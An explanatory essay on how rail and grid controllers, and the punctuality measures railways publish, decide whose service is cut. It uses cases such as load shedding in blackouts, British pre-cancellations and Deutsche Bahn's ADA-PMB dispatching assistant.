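# Whose losses count when automated controllers of railways and power grids cut service to some users

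## How a controller comes to sacrifice some users

Railways, electricity grids and hospitals serve many people with limited track, power or equipment. When there isn't enough for everyone, somebody has to go without, and the choice of who can change the total loss. On railways and grids, software can make that choice or propose it to a person.

A controller is software that chooses or recommends actions on a shared network, such as cancelling a train or disconnecting a district. Its designers have to give it an objective function, which is a quantity to minimize or maximize, such as total minutes of delay. They also give it constraints, which are conditions that every permitted action must meet regardless of its effect on the objective.

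*An Efficient MaxSAT-DDD Approach for Train Rescheduling via Precedence Propagation* (2026), which presents a method for re-timing trains after a disturbance, has both in a simple form. The software looks for the timetable with the lowest value of

c₁(δ₁) + c₂(δ₂) + c₃(δ₃) + …

where δ₁ is the number of minutes by which train 1 reaches its destination late (an early train scores zero) and c₁ converts those minutes into a cost. The constraints fix the earliest time at which each train may start, the order in which it passes along its route, and the separation that the signalling rules require between trains. So the software may hold one train to let another pass if that lowers the sum. It may not run two trains too close together, however many minutes that would save.

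A sum of this kind does not limit any single train's delay. If the timetable with the lowest total contains one very late train, the software will select that timetable. The result is a concentrated loss, in which a few identifiable users lose heavily so that many others lose less.

### A late train

Trains cannot steer around each other, so a late train holds up those behind it on the same track. Network Rail, the company that runs most of Britain's tracks, explains to passengers in *Knock-on delays* that critical parts of the network run at close to 100 per cent of capacity at peak times, which leaves no slack to absorb a delay. In its example, a vehicle hits a bridge near Cheltenham. Six hours later, congestion and delays are still spreading, and twenty hours later, trains in several parts of the country are running or starting late.

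To stop delays from spreading, Network Rail may cancel trains with fewer passengers, or trains whose passengers have another way to travel, so that delayed trains have room to finish their journeys. It may also skip stops, turn a train back before its last station, or cancel every train in an area for an hour. Each of these measures frees some track but leaves particular passengers worse off, such as those waiting at a skipped stop. Railway companies are reluctant to cancel trains. *Late Train-Crew Rescheduling* (2025), a study of how to cover for absent drivers, treats cancellation as an option to avoid because it costs the company money, takes up staff time and may severely delay passengers.

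A dispatcher or controller that cancels a train chooses who bears the loss. The people booked on that train have to wait for the next one, and the length of that wait is roughly known beforehand. When a train breaks down on the line, the delay falls on whoever happens to be behind it.

### A grid short of supply

A grid can store very little electricity, so power stations must generate it as customers use it. If demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current falls below its normal level, which is 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. A large fall can damage turbines, so generators disconnect, which reduces supply further.

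Load shedding breaks this loop by deliberately disconnecting customers so that demand matches supply. Utilities often disconnect a whole feeder, a power line serving one area, so everyone on the line loses power together. A feeder is usually the smallest unit that an operator can disconnect remotely.

On 9 August 2019, Britain's grid automatically cut power to over a million customers. The fullest account is E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), the review by a committee of government, regulator and industry. Lightning struck a transmission line at 16:52. A gas power station, an offshore wind farm and many small generators then dropped at least 2,000 megawatts of supply, about twice the reserve held by the system operator, National Grid ESO. The frequency fell to 49.1 Hz, began to recover, and dropped again to 48.8 Hz when another turbine at the gas station stopped.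 Relays, which are automatic switches, then carried out the first of nine pre-programmed stages of disconnection, cutting about 4 per cent of demand. All the affected customers had power back within 45 minutes. In its *Interim Report into the Low Frequency Demand Disconnection (LFDD)* (2019), written a week after the event, National Grid ESO put the share at about 5 per cent and explained that the cut was meant "to protect the other 95%".

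The North American blackout of August 2003 came more from overloaded lines than from falling frequency. When a line trips out of service, its power shifts to the remaining lines, which may then overload and trip too. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, before one critical line failed at 16:05:57, could have averted the blackout. The local utility, FirstEnergy, had no automatic load shedding and did not try to shed load by hand. The blackout cut off 61,800 MW, about forty times as much, across an area of some 50 million people. Parts of the United States waited four days for power, and estimates of the American cost ranged from 4 to 10 billion dollars. The 1,500 MW figure is an estimate from modelling, but the investigators stood by it in public. In the Los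 Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, an adviser to the head of the federal energy regulator described the alternative to the wider blackout as "a local Ohio problem".

Cutting service to some users is easier to justify on the grid than on the railway, at least in the extreme case. Cleveland lost power in the blackout anyway, so a household there would probably have been better off losing power for an hour or two to save the grid. Passengers on a cancelled train get no such benefit, because they would have arrived sooner if their train had run.

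Service is also easier to restore after a controlled cut than after a collapse, because the operator knows which lines are off, the equipment is undamaged, and reconnection can start as soon as supply returns. On the island of Newfoundland, according to NL Hydro's *What is Under Frequency Load Shedding?*, the utility's automatic scheme cuts off blocks of customers roughly five to eight times a year, different blocks each time, and rarely for more than 30 minutes. But local utilities cannot always rotate a cut among customers, according to *Load Shed* (2024), a fact sheet from PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States. When a particular line or substation is the problem, the same few customers stay off until it is repaired.

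Cutting off some customers does not always keep the power on for others. In Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the automatic schemes disconnected customers as designed, but the whole peninsula still lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) explains that the cause was excess voltage, which load shedding could not correct. Some regions waited up to 16 hours for power to return, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

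Grid operators have gentler steps to try before they order blackouts. On 3 July 2026, during a heat wave, PJM ordered cuts only from customers who had signed contracts to reduce their use in emergencies in return for payment (McLaughlin 2026, *Largest US power grid PJM orders emergency curbs*, Reuters). Customers on an ordinary feeder have not agreed to any cuts, and they may be closer to one than they think. On 20 July, another operator used some or all of its reserves and warned that it might have to order blackouts, though in the end it did not (McLaughlin 2026, *Grid operator in US central states warns of potential rolling blackouts*).

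### A hospital with too few ventilators

Triage is the ranking of patients for treatment when there is not enough for all. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many health systems had to plan for a shortage of ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients who cannot. The introduction to *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* describes rationing as identifying critically ill patients from whom doctors will withhold or withdraw a ventilator.

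*Utilitarianism and the pandemic* proposes a step-by-step procedure for allocating ventilators that gives first priority to patients with the highest chance of surviving and the shortest need for the machine, because that order saves the most lives. Suppose one ventilator is free for twenty days. One patient needs it for all twenty and has a 20 per cent chance of surviving with it. Two others need it for ten days each, and each has an 80 per cent chance. If all three would die without it, giving it to the first patient saves 0.2 lives on average, and giving it to the other two in turn saves 1.6. New York State's guidelines also allocate ventilators by likelihood of survival, according to *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*.

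A late train or an overloaded line spreads its trouble to others, and cutting service to some users stops the spread. Ventilator triage is different, because a patient without a ventilator does not cause the next patient's lungs to fail. Triage raises the total benefit only by making better use of a fixed number of machines. The loss is also far more serious, since the patient who goes without may die and cannot be compensated by rotating the cuts later. When a ventilator breaks down, the harm falls on whoever is attached to it, but under triage somebody has chosen who goes without and must be able to justify that choice.

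### Ten trains

Suppose a late train carries 60 people and nine trains behind it carry 100 each. If the late train runs, its 60 passengers arrive 20 minutes late and each of the 900 passengers behind it is delayed by 4 minutes. If the dispatcher cancels it, its 60 passengers wait 60 minutes for another service and nobody else is late. Passenger-minutes are minutes of delay multiplied by the number of people delayed.

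| | Late train runs | Late train cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people on the late train | 20 minutes each (1,200 in all) | 60 minutes each (3,600 in all) |
| 900 people on the trains behind | 4 minutes each (3,600 in all) | no delay |
| Total passenger-minutes | 4,800 | 3,600 |
| Average delay per person | 5 minutes | 3.75 minutes |
| Worst delay for any one person | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |

A controller that minimises total passenger-minutes of delay will cancel the train. Cancelling it delays 60 passengers by another 40 minutes each to save 900 others 4 minutes each. This cuts the total by a quarter but triples the worst delay.

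The result depends on how full the late train is. Each passenger adds 20 passenger-minutes to the total if the train runs and 60 if it is cancelled, so with the other figures unchanged, cancelling gives the lower total only if fewer than 90 people are aboard. Network Rail's preference for cancelling emptier trains follows the same arithmetic.

### Whose losses, and why a sum

The table counts people, but an objective of the kind given earlier adds up delays by train. If the late train runs, it is 20 minutes late and nine other trains are 4 minutes late, for a total of 56 train-minutes. The total for cancelling it depends on how the railway scores a train that never arrives. If the railway scores it as 60 minutes late, cancelling is slightly worse than running the train, the reverse of the result for passengers. If the railway leaves it out of the count, cancelling gets the best possible score,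 a total delay of zero, even though 60 people wait on a platform for an hour.

Some designers do count the passengers who are left behind. In *Learning-based model predictive control for passenger-oriented train rescheduling with flexible train composition* (2025), the objective multiplies each train's delay by the number of passengers on board and adds the expected wait of people who could not board.

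Even when everyone is counted, a sum may not be the right way to compare losses. A sum treats ten people who each lose 4 minutes as equal to one person who loses 40. Most of the 900 would hardly notice 4 minutes, while an hour may make some of the 60 miss a flight or a hospital appointment. A controller could give weight to the worst-off person as well as to the total, but the two can lead to different actions, as they do in the ten-train example. Philosophers call adding up losses across people "aggregation", and they disagree about when it is legitimate.

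### Software that recommends and software that acts

Both questions need an answer before any software runs, and getting the answers right matters more when no person reviews the software's decisions before they take effect.

Some software recommends changes and leaves the decision to people. *Guided Exploration of Iterative Schedule Modifications* (2026) is a design study of one such tool, for railway planners who assign locomotives and trainsets to services. The planners select a target, such as predicted delay, and the tool ranks possible changes to the plan by their estimated effect on it. They can open a candidate to compare its effects on other measures, including maintenance time and distance run empty. But the choice of target can still do harm, because the ranking uses nothing else. If the target is delay, a change that does little for delay but much for another measure ranks low,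 and a busy planner may never open it.

Some controllers cut service without human approval, as the relays that disconnected a million British customers in 2019 did. Grids need automatic relays because a failure can spread faster than people can respond. The cascade in the 2003 North American blackout began slowly, but after about 16:09 it took only three more minutes to finish, and the task force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade once it has started. In Spain in 2025, operators had equipment that could have absorbed some of the excess voltage, but they had to switch it by hand and ran out of time. Many utilities combine automatic and manual control. The American Public Power Association's *Electric System Load Shedding Practices and Considerations Amid Increased Extreme Weather Events* describes load shedding in Austin, Texas, as an automated system with manual inputs, and in Lincoln,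 Nebraska, as mainly manual.

Because the software acts within seconds, people have to choose whom to cut, and check that choice, long before an emergency. In Britain the local network companies install the relays and have some discretion over which customers each stage disconnects, though the layout of the wires largely determines this. Mistakes in the relays can also go unnoticed until an emergency. On 9 August 2019 one company's relays disconnected 22 MW of demand in Scotland at 48.8 Hz, when the rules required no cut there until the frequency fell to 48.5 Hz. E3C traced the error to a wrong setting on the company's equipment.

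## Choosing what counts as a loss: how railways measure punctuality

Railways measured their delays long before software could act on them. Most publish a punctuality rate, the share of trains, stops or passengers that arrive within a set number of minutes of the timetable. Managers work to that rate, and at Deutsche Bahn, Germany's state-owned railway, it helps determine executives' variable pay, according to *Punctuality*, a page of the company's annual report. People are likely to judge an automated controller by the same rate because they already have it. If the rate leaves out some passengers' losses, a controller can cut off their service without lowering its score.

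### What goes into the percentage

Countries differ in how late a train can be and still count as on time. When Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), chose its measures for 2026 to 2029, it listed the limits in 15 other European countries in *CP7 passenger train performance reset* (2024). Denmark allows 3 minutes, Germany 5 minutes and 59 seconds, and Romania 20 minutes. The list gives 5 minutes for France, but Stoll, Kogel and Niessen describe French limits that increase with the length of the run, so that a high-speed train from Paris to Montpellier counts as punctual up to 15 minutes late.

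Once a train is later than the limit, further delay does not change the score, so staff who work to the score have little reason to hurry that train along. ORR used to apply a one-minute limit in England and Wales. Some of the organisations it consulted argued that a longer limit would stop staff from giving up on trains that had just missed the one-minute limit, and ORR moved to three minutes from April 2026. Staff now have a reason to hurry a train that is two minutes late, but still have little reason to hurry one that is ten minutes late.

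Which trains a railway counts matters more than how late a train can be and still count as on time. Deutsche Bahn compares scheduled with actual arrivals for every "performed" run, so its figure leaves out trains that never ran. SBB, the Swiss federal railway, treats a train as on time if it is less than three minutes late and a cancelled train as not on time. Sweden's official statistics also count cancelled trains against punctuality. Transport Analysis' *Train performance* defines the main Swedish figure, the Combined Performance Measure, as the share of scheduled trains that arrived on time. The agency publishes it for several time limits so that readers can choose their own.

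Some German regions measure cancellations separately from punctuality. For regional trains in North Rhine-Westphalia, cancellations do not affect the punctuality rate because they are a criterion of their own, according to the Kompetenzcenter Integraler Taktfahrplan NRW, which publishes the state's figures. ORR rejected a single combined measure, partly because separate figures are simpler for passengers and let front-line staff see how their own actions make a difference. But separate figures protect passengers on cancelled trains only if the railway publishes them side by side and managers answer for both.

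In *Zuverlässigkeit und Pünktlichkeit 2022*, VBB, the regional transport association for Berlin and Brandenburg, counted a train as cancelled if it was more than 59 minutes late, or if its delay was longer than the interval between trains on its line. On a line with a train every 20 minutes, a train that was 25 minutes late would count as cancelled, and its passengers could already have caught the next one.

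All these rules measure the punctuality of trains, but a passenger on a punctual train can still be delayed. SBB gives the example of a train that counts as on time because it arrives less than three minutes late, although some of its passengers miss their connection. It therefore also publishes the share of connections reached. A connection counts as reached if passengers had at least the minimum time needed to change trains.

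An older Swiss method counted both late arrivals and missed connections. *Customer Punctuality* (Tischhauser, 2012), a presentation of SBB's approach at the time, gives an example with 100 passengers. Eight arrived more than 3 minutes late, and two of the 20 who had to change trains missed their connection. The other 90 arrived on time, so customer punctuality was 90 per cent. SBB made customer punctuality one of its top company-wide targets.

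Deutsche Bahn also publishes a punctuality figure for whole journeys, which was 67.4 per cent for long-distance services in 2024, when 62.5 per cent of its long-distance trains were punctual. The page that gives both figures does not define the whole-journey figure, give a time limit for it, or explain how it counts passengers who missed a connection or whose train never ran. Members of the German parliament described what seems to be the same figure as the share of travellers who reached their destination on time, and put it at 69.6 per cent for January to November 2023. Their question is reprinted in the reply from the federal government (Bundesregierung), *Kosten durch Zugverspätungen und Zugausfälle bei der Deutschen Bahn AG*.

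That description leaves the definition unclear. Deutsche Bahn's passenger figure is about five percentage points above its train figure, even though one would expect the late arrivals caused by missed connections and cancellations to push it lower. The time limit for whole journeys may be more generous, punctual trains may carry more people, or the figure may omit some of the passengers who fared worst. Until the company publishes a definition, nobody should give this number to a controller as its target.

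### The ten trains, scored

In the ten-train example, running the late train delays its 60 passengers by 20 minutes and 900 others by 4 minutes. Cancelling it makes the 60 wait an hour but delays nobody else. The table shows how each choice scores under different rules.

| Measure | Late train runs | Late train cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Trains that ran, under 6 minutes late (Deutsche Bahn's rule) | 90% | 100% |
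| All scheduled trains, under 6 minutes late | 90% | 90% |
| All passengers, under 6 minutes late | 93.75% | 93.75% |
| All scheduled trains, under 3 minutes late (SBB's rule) | 0% | 90% |
| Average lateness per passenger | 5 minutes | 3.75 minutes |

If the railway leaves cancelled trains out, cancelling the late train raises punctuality from nine trains out of ten to nine out of nine. Counting the cancelled train as not on time removes this reward but adds no penalty, because the train already counted as not on time when it was 20 minutes late. Counting passengers instead of trains also gives the same result whether or not the train is cancelled, because the same 60 people out of 960 are late either way.

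Under SBB's three-minute limit, all ten trains fail if the late one runs, because the nine behind it are 4 minutes late. Only one fails if the dispatcher cancels the late train. A punctuality rate can therefore favour cancellations even when it counts them as failures. The result also depends on whether the delays to the other trains fall just inside or just outside the limit.

Average lateness has no such threshold. ORR's version, Average Passenger Lateness, weights each train's delay by the number of people expected to get off and also allows for cancelled trains. In the example, it favours cancelling for the same reason that passenger-minutes do. Any such average depends on how long the railway assumes people on a cancelled train have to wait. According to Tischhauser, SBB added a flat 30 minutes for every passenger who missed a connection or whose train it had cancelled. That may suit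 a line with a train every half hour, but it would record 1,800 passenger-minutes for the 60 people in the example, half of what they actually lost. If the next train were three hours away, it would still record 1,800 and favour cancelling, although the true loss would be 10,800 passenger-minutes, more than twice the loss from running the late train.

A railway can fix this by using the actual time until the next train with room. Even then, none of the figures in the table shows that one group lost an hour. Showing that requires an additional figure, such as the longest wait or the number of people who arrived more than an hour late.

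### Trains removed before 22:00

Britain keeps a separate cancellations score, the share of planned trains that the railway cancelled. A full cancellation counts as one and a part cancellation as half. A transport minister told Parliament that a train is fully cancelled if it runs less than half of its planned journey, and part-cancelled if it runs at least half but not all of it, or misses a stop (Mather, 2025, *Railways*). The planned trains are those in the timetable at 22:00 the evening before, so a train that the operator removes at 21:30 does not count as planned or cancelled. The railway calls such a removal pre-cancellation, or P-coding.

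The cut-off is useful when a storm is coming, because the operator and Network Rail can replace the whole timetable with a reduced one and measure punctuality against that. During 2022, however, operators increasingly used the same mechanism to remove individual trains for which they had no crew or no suitable rolling stock. *Resource Availability Shortage “P*-Coded” Pre-Cancellations* (Alshaker, 2023), a letter from a director of ORR to Network Rail, described the harm. A train that passengers expected to catch when they went to bed could be gone from the timetable by morning, with no sign that it had ever been there, and this could also affect their right to compensation for delay. The industry's data on causes of delay left these trains out, which made it a poor basis for deciding what to fix.

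The worst case was TransPennine Express, which runs trains across the north of England. Between 5 February and 4 March 2023, it fully pre-cancelled 1,093 trains and part pre-cancelled another 532 for lack of crew, according to ORR (2023). ORR's *Pre-cancellation issues continue* (2023) put the company's official cancellations score at 7.2 per cent, and at 23.8 per cent with these trains included. The official score was therefore less than a third of the full figure. The official trend was misleading too. ORR's *Passenger rail performance* (2023) put the previous four weeks at 8.9 per cent officially and 23.7 per cent with pre-cancellations. The official score had improved by 1.7 points, while the service was as bad as before.

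TransPennine Express was an extreme case. Eight of the 24 operators reported pre-cancellations of this type in February. Including them raised the national score by only 0.4 points, to 3.3 per cent, even though passengers in one region suffered a very large loss.

In January 2023, ORR told train companies to stop using the emergency mechanism for shortages of staff and trains. It asked Network Rail to coordinate a replacement and to send in a plan and timeline by 10 March. In the meantime, it required the companies to supply figures for these pre-cancellations, which it published alongside the official ones. ORR's letter asked for a method that would let operators keep cancelling trains early, rather than on the day, but would keep those trains visible to passengers and count the cancellations under their true cause. As Alshaker pointed out, early notice lets passengers plan, gives staff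 time to arrange replacement transport, and reduces knock-on delays.

Agreement proved harder than ORR had expected. By the summer of 2024, the industry was recording the same event in several ways, according to *Late notice pre-cancellations* (Helfet, 2024), a later letter from the regulator. Many operators reclassified their own pre-cancellations so that they counted. Others left them out, and some did not pre-cancel at all and so had more cancellations on the day. Network Rail and some others also disputed the definition. They held that a train removed before 22:00 was not part of the planned service, even if the departure board showed it as cancelled. Helfet replied that this was unlikely to make sense to passengers.

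The official figures for 2026 still use the 22:00 timetable. ORR's *Passenger rail performance* (2026), the release for January to March, gives a score of 3.2 per cent, which excludes trains removed before the cut-off. ORR's adjusted score, which includes them, is also 3.2 per cent to one decimal place, so pre-cancellation for lack of staff or trains now makes almost no difference to the national score. ORR reports that the score rose to 4.1 per cent in the following quarter.

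The adjusted score does not cover every cancelled train. As ORR's *P-coded cancellations* (2024) explains, the data cover only shortages of staff or rolling stock. Neither score includes trains that the railway removes early because of flood risk or damaged track. Most trains lost to strikes are also left out, since operators usually remove them from the timetable days or weeks ahead. A British government analysis, *Strike action impact on rail service levels*, estimated that national strikes reduced services by about 5 per cent in the year to March 2023, in addition to the official cancellations score of 3.8 per cent.

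Transport Focus, the official watchdog for passengers, wanted ORR to count every train in the long-term timetable that did not make it into the final plan for the day, whoever asked for its removal and however early. Its reply to the regulator, *Late notice pre-cancellations* (2024), proposed exempting engineering work and public holidays if the railway had announced the changes in good time. Transport Focus argues that a railway that cannot show how many trains it lost to flood risk will struggle to make the case for spending money on flooding.

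That proposal suits a controller better than the existing rule does. Under the existing rule, software that plans the next day's crews and minimises the official score would do best to remove a doubtful train at 21:50, even if it might find a driver by waiting half an hour. If the time of removal did not affect the count, the software could weigh the value of early notice against the chance that the train will run. Helfet's letter also mentions a cut-off 72 hours before departure, which would work for crew shortages that emerge the day before but would leave the same gap in the count for problems the railway knows about more than 72 hours ahead.

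### Two German trains

A British operator could improve its score by cancelling a train early, but a German one can do so by cancelling at any time, because Deutsche Bahn's punctuality rate covers only trains that ran. The news magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that the company did this deliberately in September 2025. Logan's *DB accused of cancelling delayed trains to improve punctuality stats* summarises the report, which drew on internal memoranda and staff chat groups. On 11 September Deutsche Bahn cancelled a delayed high-speed train at Cologne. On 16 September it cancelled a service from Munich to Hamburg and told passengers it was short of staff, but according to the chats the real reason was the punctuality figure. Employees told the magazine that both trains continued to their destinations without passengers.

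Deutsche Bahn denied that it generally cancels delayed trains that are fit to run to improve its statistics, but accepted that it sometimes cancels trains early. A spokesperson said the company has to limit delays to other trains as well as the one directly affected, and that cancelling made sense in these two cases only because the passengers had other ways to travel. NPR's *Germany's train service is one of Europe's worst* also includes a written denial in which the company said the report relied on "chat messages between dispatchers" and not on the data behind the statistics.

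The written denial does not answer the accusation, because the punctuality rate leaves out cancelled trains and so can be raised this way without falsifying any data. The dispute is about why the train was cancelled. The company's reason is a serious one, and it is the same reason that favours cancelling in the ten-train example. When cancelling a late train both protects the trains behind it and improves the published rate, the decision alone does not show which of the two the dispatcher had in mind.

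If the employees are right that the trains ran on empty, the company's reason looks weaker. An empty train still occupies the track, so this frees less room for other trains than taking it off the line. Running empty does save time at platforms, and it brings the train to where its next service starts. A railway that wanted to defend such a decision could publish how many minutes it expected to save on other trains and how long the displaced passengers had to wait.

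Two trains are too few to show a pattern. osna.fm's *Train Punctuality* reported that the chairman of the train drivers' union GDL called the practice an "open secret" among staff, but the union has its own disputes with the company. National figures show that cancellations have risen, but not why. In the first half of 2026, 8 per cent of Deutsche Bahn's long-distance trains were cancelled for all or part of their route, three points more than a year earlier, according to a report by the news agency dpa in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Fernverkehr der Deutschen Bahn*. The share was 12 per cent in the first half of 2024, which the transport ministry attributed to strikes. A Green member of parliament who had asked for the figures said that cancellations and delays often came from faults on the trains.

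Meanwhile the punctuality rate kept falling, from 62.5 per cent in 2024 to 60.1 per cent in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *German railway punctuality deteriorated further in 2025* (2026), and to 58.7 per cent in the first half of 2026. If managers were cancelling trains to raise the rate, they did not cancel enough to stop the decline. Had the company counted cancelled trains as late, the 2026 figure would have been between 54 and 58.7 per cent, depending on how many of the 8 per cent did not run at all.

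### What passengers would count

Passengers might reasonably have a say in what counts as a cancellation. Transport Focus' *Measuring train performance* (2024) reports their views from September and October of that year. Working with ORR and Network Rail, the watchdog held 14 online discussion groups and 26 longer interviews, then surveyed 2,000 rail passengers across Britain.

In a survey about trains that skip stops or turn back early, 57 per cent of passengers said that any missed stop should count as a full cancellation. The other 43 per cent were content with the present rule, which usually counts half. Since April 2026 ORR has also used a measure based on the share of station stops that the railway cancels. A train that skips one of its ten stops adds a tenth of a train to that score, compared with half a train under the main measure and a whole train in the view of most passengers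 surveyed. The stop-based measure fairly reflects how much of the service ran, but it gives little weight to skipping a small station, even though the people waiting there had no train.

The answers on pre-cancellation depended on how much notice people would get. Of those surveyed, 72 per cent would accept leaving a train out of the statistics if the railway removed it three months ahead. The share fell to 53 per cent for two weeks and 43 per cent for one week. Only 30 per cent would accept it for a train removed the day before, as the current British rule allows. A 72-hour cut-off would probably not have majority support either.

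The researchers also asked which mattered more, punctuality or fewer cancellations. From a list of four aims, 39 per cent of respondents chose fewer cancellations and 36 per cent chose better punctuality. When respondents had only two options for a long journey, such as London to Manchester, 64 per cent chose punctuality and 36 per cent chose fewer cancellations and less widespread disruption.

The 64 per cent does not show that passengers want late trains cancelled to keep the others on time, though a railway could quote it in support of doing so. Transport Focus suggests that people put punctuality first because they meet delays more often than cancellations. In official figures for early 2026, trains reached 13.6 per cent of recorded stops three or more minutes late, while the cancellations score was 3.2 per cent. If delays are about four times as common, someone who minds a cancellation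 three times as much as a delay will still gain more from better punctuality. People can therefore put punctuality first and still think a cancellation is much worse than a delay. Some leisure passengers in the study said it was, and one of them called a cancellation "a bit of a catastrophe".

Respondents were also choosing for themselves, and most had an ordinary chance of either misfortune. Passengers of TransPennine Express in February 2023 had an unusually high chance of cancellation, and a national sample of 2,000 can include only a few people in their position. The published summary breaks down some answers by age and type of journey, but not by whether respondents had recently had a train cancelled. It notes that major disruption can be especially hard on passengers with additional needs, because they have had to plan the journey in detail.

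No one asked the respondents to impose a loss on somebody else, either. To find out whether passengers accept the trade in the ten-train example, researchers would have to describe it to them directly, as an hour's wait for 60 people against 4 minutes for 900, and include people who are regularly among the 60.

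## What dispatching software is told to minimise

Dispatching software needs a number to compare plans while trains are still running. Its designers can use the total delay of trains, the total delay of passengers, the time people spend on platforms, or another measure instead of the punctuality rate that railways calculate afterwards and publish. The choice affects which trains the software holds and whose journeys take longer.

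### What a dispatcher can do

A dispatcher dealing with a late train has five main options, and each leaves a different group of passengers worse off.

| Action | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Change the order of trains | Passengers on the train that goes first | Passengers on the train that waits |
| Hold a train for a connection | Passengers changing from the late train | Passengers already on the held train, and people waiting further along its route |
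| Skip stops | Passengers travelling further, and people at later stations who find more room | People waiting at the skipped stations, and passengers who wanted to get off there |
| Turn back early | Passengers in the other direction, whose train starts on time | Passengers going beyond the turning point, and people waiting there |
| Cancel | Passengers on the trains behind | Everyone who planned to take the train |

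Skipping stops, turning trains back and cancelling them usually concentrate the loss on a few passengers, while holding a connection spreads a smaller loss over many. Suppose a train with 300 people aboard could wait 5 minutes for 12 passengers who would otherwise wait an hour for the next one. Waiting would cause 1,500 passenger-minutes of delay and leaving would cause 720, so software that minimises total delay would not hold the train. It would do so only if more than 25 people needed the connection.

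Researchers have mostly designed dispatching software around trains. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Mobile Data Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach*, tabulate 13 earlier models for re-planning trains after a disruption. Ten minimise delay and eight count cancellations, but seven leave out passenger demand. None has a listed objective concerning how losses are shared.

### How ADA-PMB works

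ADA-PMB is a dispatching assistant from DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn subsidiary that runs most of Germany's tracks. Richta (2025), a talk by the head of the team responsible, describes pilots on several lines, starting with the Berlin suburban railway in 2020.

The software starts with live data from the operations centres: the timetable, the trains, the track layout and any restrictions on its use. It then turns the situation into variables and inequalities. Some variables, such as the time at which a train reaches a junction, can take any value. Others can only be 0 or 1, such as which of two trains goes first. A problem with both kinds is called a mixed-integer problem. A standard way to write the choice between trains A and B is

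t_B ≥ t_A + s − M(1 − z)
t_A ≥ t_B + s − M·z

where t_A and t_B are the times at which the trains reach the junction, s is the separation they need, and M is a very large number. If z is 1, the second line always holds and the first forces B to wait for A. If z is 0, A waits for B.

Next, the software looks for the values that minimise the total delay at passenger stops. It uses branch and bound, a method that splits the possible plans into groups and discards a group once it cannot contain a better plan than one already found. The number of combinations still grows quickly with the number of trains. DB InfraGO aims for an answer in under 60 seconds where fast and slow trains share the tracks, and in under 30 seconds on suburban railways. To save time, the software starts from its previous solution and uses machine learning to estimate likely speeds for trains not covered by that solution.

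Finally, ADA-PMB turns the solution into recommendations, such as letting one train overtake another or sending a train to a different track. A dispatcher accepts or rejects each one, and a signaller checks that it is safe and carries it out. On parts of the line from Munich to Lindau, which no dispatcher supervises, signallers began using the recommendations themselves in 2025.

ADA-PMB recommends the order of trains, their tracks, where they pass each other and, in Berlin, where they turn. Its recommendations do not include cancelling a train, skipping a stop or holding a connection, so it cannot impose the hour's wait in the ten-train example. It can still make one train wait several times to let others past. Richta mentions no limit on how long the software may hold a single train.

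### The Frankfurt figures

DB InfraGO has published one measurement of the effect, for recommendations about merging trains between Hanau and Frankfurt. Dispatchers followed 7,183 of the 10,231 recommendations, or about 70 per cent. The company estimated how the trains' lateness changed at points along the route, and trains that ran in the recommended order did better by about 100 seconds on average. The effect was largest at Hanau West and weak at Frankfurt's main station.

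The same 70 per cent and 100 seconds appear in German Data Science Days' *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn*, a presentation by two Deutsche Bahn managers in March 2024. The figures therefore describe an early stage of the Frankfurt pilot and do not cover the lines that joined later.

A larger difficulty is that dispatchers chose which recommendations to follow. A dispatcher who knows that a train has a faulty door may reject advice to send it first. The train loses time whatever the order, but the comparison counts that loss as an effect of rejecting the advice. Dispatchers would also have chosen some of the 7,183 recommended orders without the software, so it saved no time in those cases. The comparison shows that trains did better when dispatchers' choices matched the software's recommendations, but not how many seconds the software saved.

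DB InfraGO could test whether the software's recommendations reduce delay overall by hiding them during randomly chosen hours and comparing the total delay of all trains, including those that waited, with the total in the other hours. Trains could gain 100 seconds on average even if some lost several minutes, and the average does not show whether the same trains lost time each day.

### Fair to companies, not necessarily to passengers

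DB InfraGO belongs to the same group as Deutsche Bahn's own train companies, which share the tracks with competitors. Its dispatching must not favour any train company. *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb* (Richta, 2025) says the need to prove this was a main reason for building ADA-PMB around mathematical optimisation. An optimiser has an explicit objective and explicit constraints, so DB InfraGO could show the Federal Network Agency, Germany's rail regulator, how the software works.

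This rule protects companies. Whether it helps passengers on lightly used trains depends on how the software adds up delays. Suppose a long-distance train with 400 people and a regional train with 80 reach a junction together, and whichever goes second will be 3 minutes late for the rest of its run. The long-distance train has one stop left in the area, and the regional train has five.

| What the software adds up | Regional train waits | Long-distance train waits | Choice |
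|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of delay per train | 3 | 3 | Either |
| Minutes of delay at every stop | 15 | 3 | Hold the long-distance train |
| Passenger-minutes | 240 | 1,200 | Hold the regional train |

None of the three sums depends on which company runs a train, but they weight passengers very differently. Richta gives ADA-PMB's aim as minimising delay at passenger stops and does not mention passenger numbers. If ADA-PMB adds up the delay at every stop, it works like the middle row and favours trains that stop often, however few people are on them. Passengers on a lightly used stopping train would then do better than under a passenger-weighted total.

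That protection is a side effect of the formula. It would disappear if DB InfraGO weighted trains by passengers, even if the new formula still treated every company alike. The software could also hold the same quiet branch-line train every morning and still treat companies equally, as long as it would hold any other company's train in the same position.

Research on fairness in railways is often about companies too. *Towards Equitable Rail Service Allocation Through Fairness-Oriented Timetabling in Liberalized Markets* (2025) presents a method for dividing track among competing operators. The method scores each timetable by multiplying revenue by a measure of fairness, so a timetable with 10 per cent more revenue but 10 per cent less fairness scores slightly lower. When requested services conflict, the software repeatedly picks the operator that has fared worst and schedules whichever of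 its services most improves fairness. This does not help a passenger who loses their only train if the operator has done well elsewhere.

### KI Dispo

Train companies have their own dispatchers, who manage the company's trains and staff and look after passengers' connections. Deutsche Bahn has built a separate assistant for them, KI Dispo. According to the 2024 presentation, ADA-PMB is meant to improve punctuality across the network, while KI Dispo is meant to improve the punctuality of passengers.

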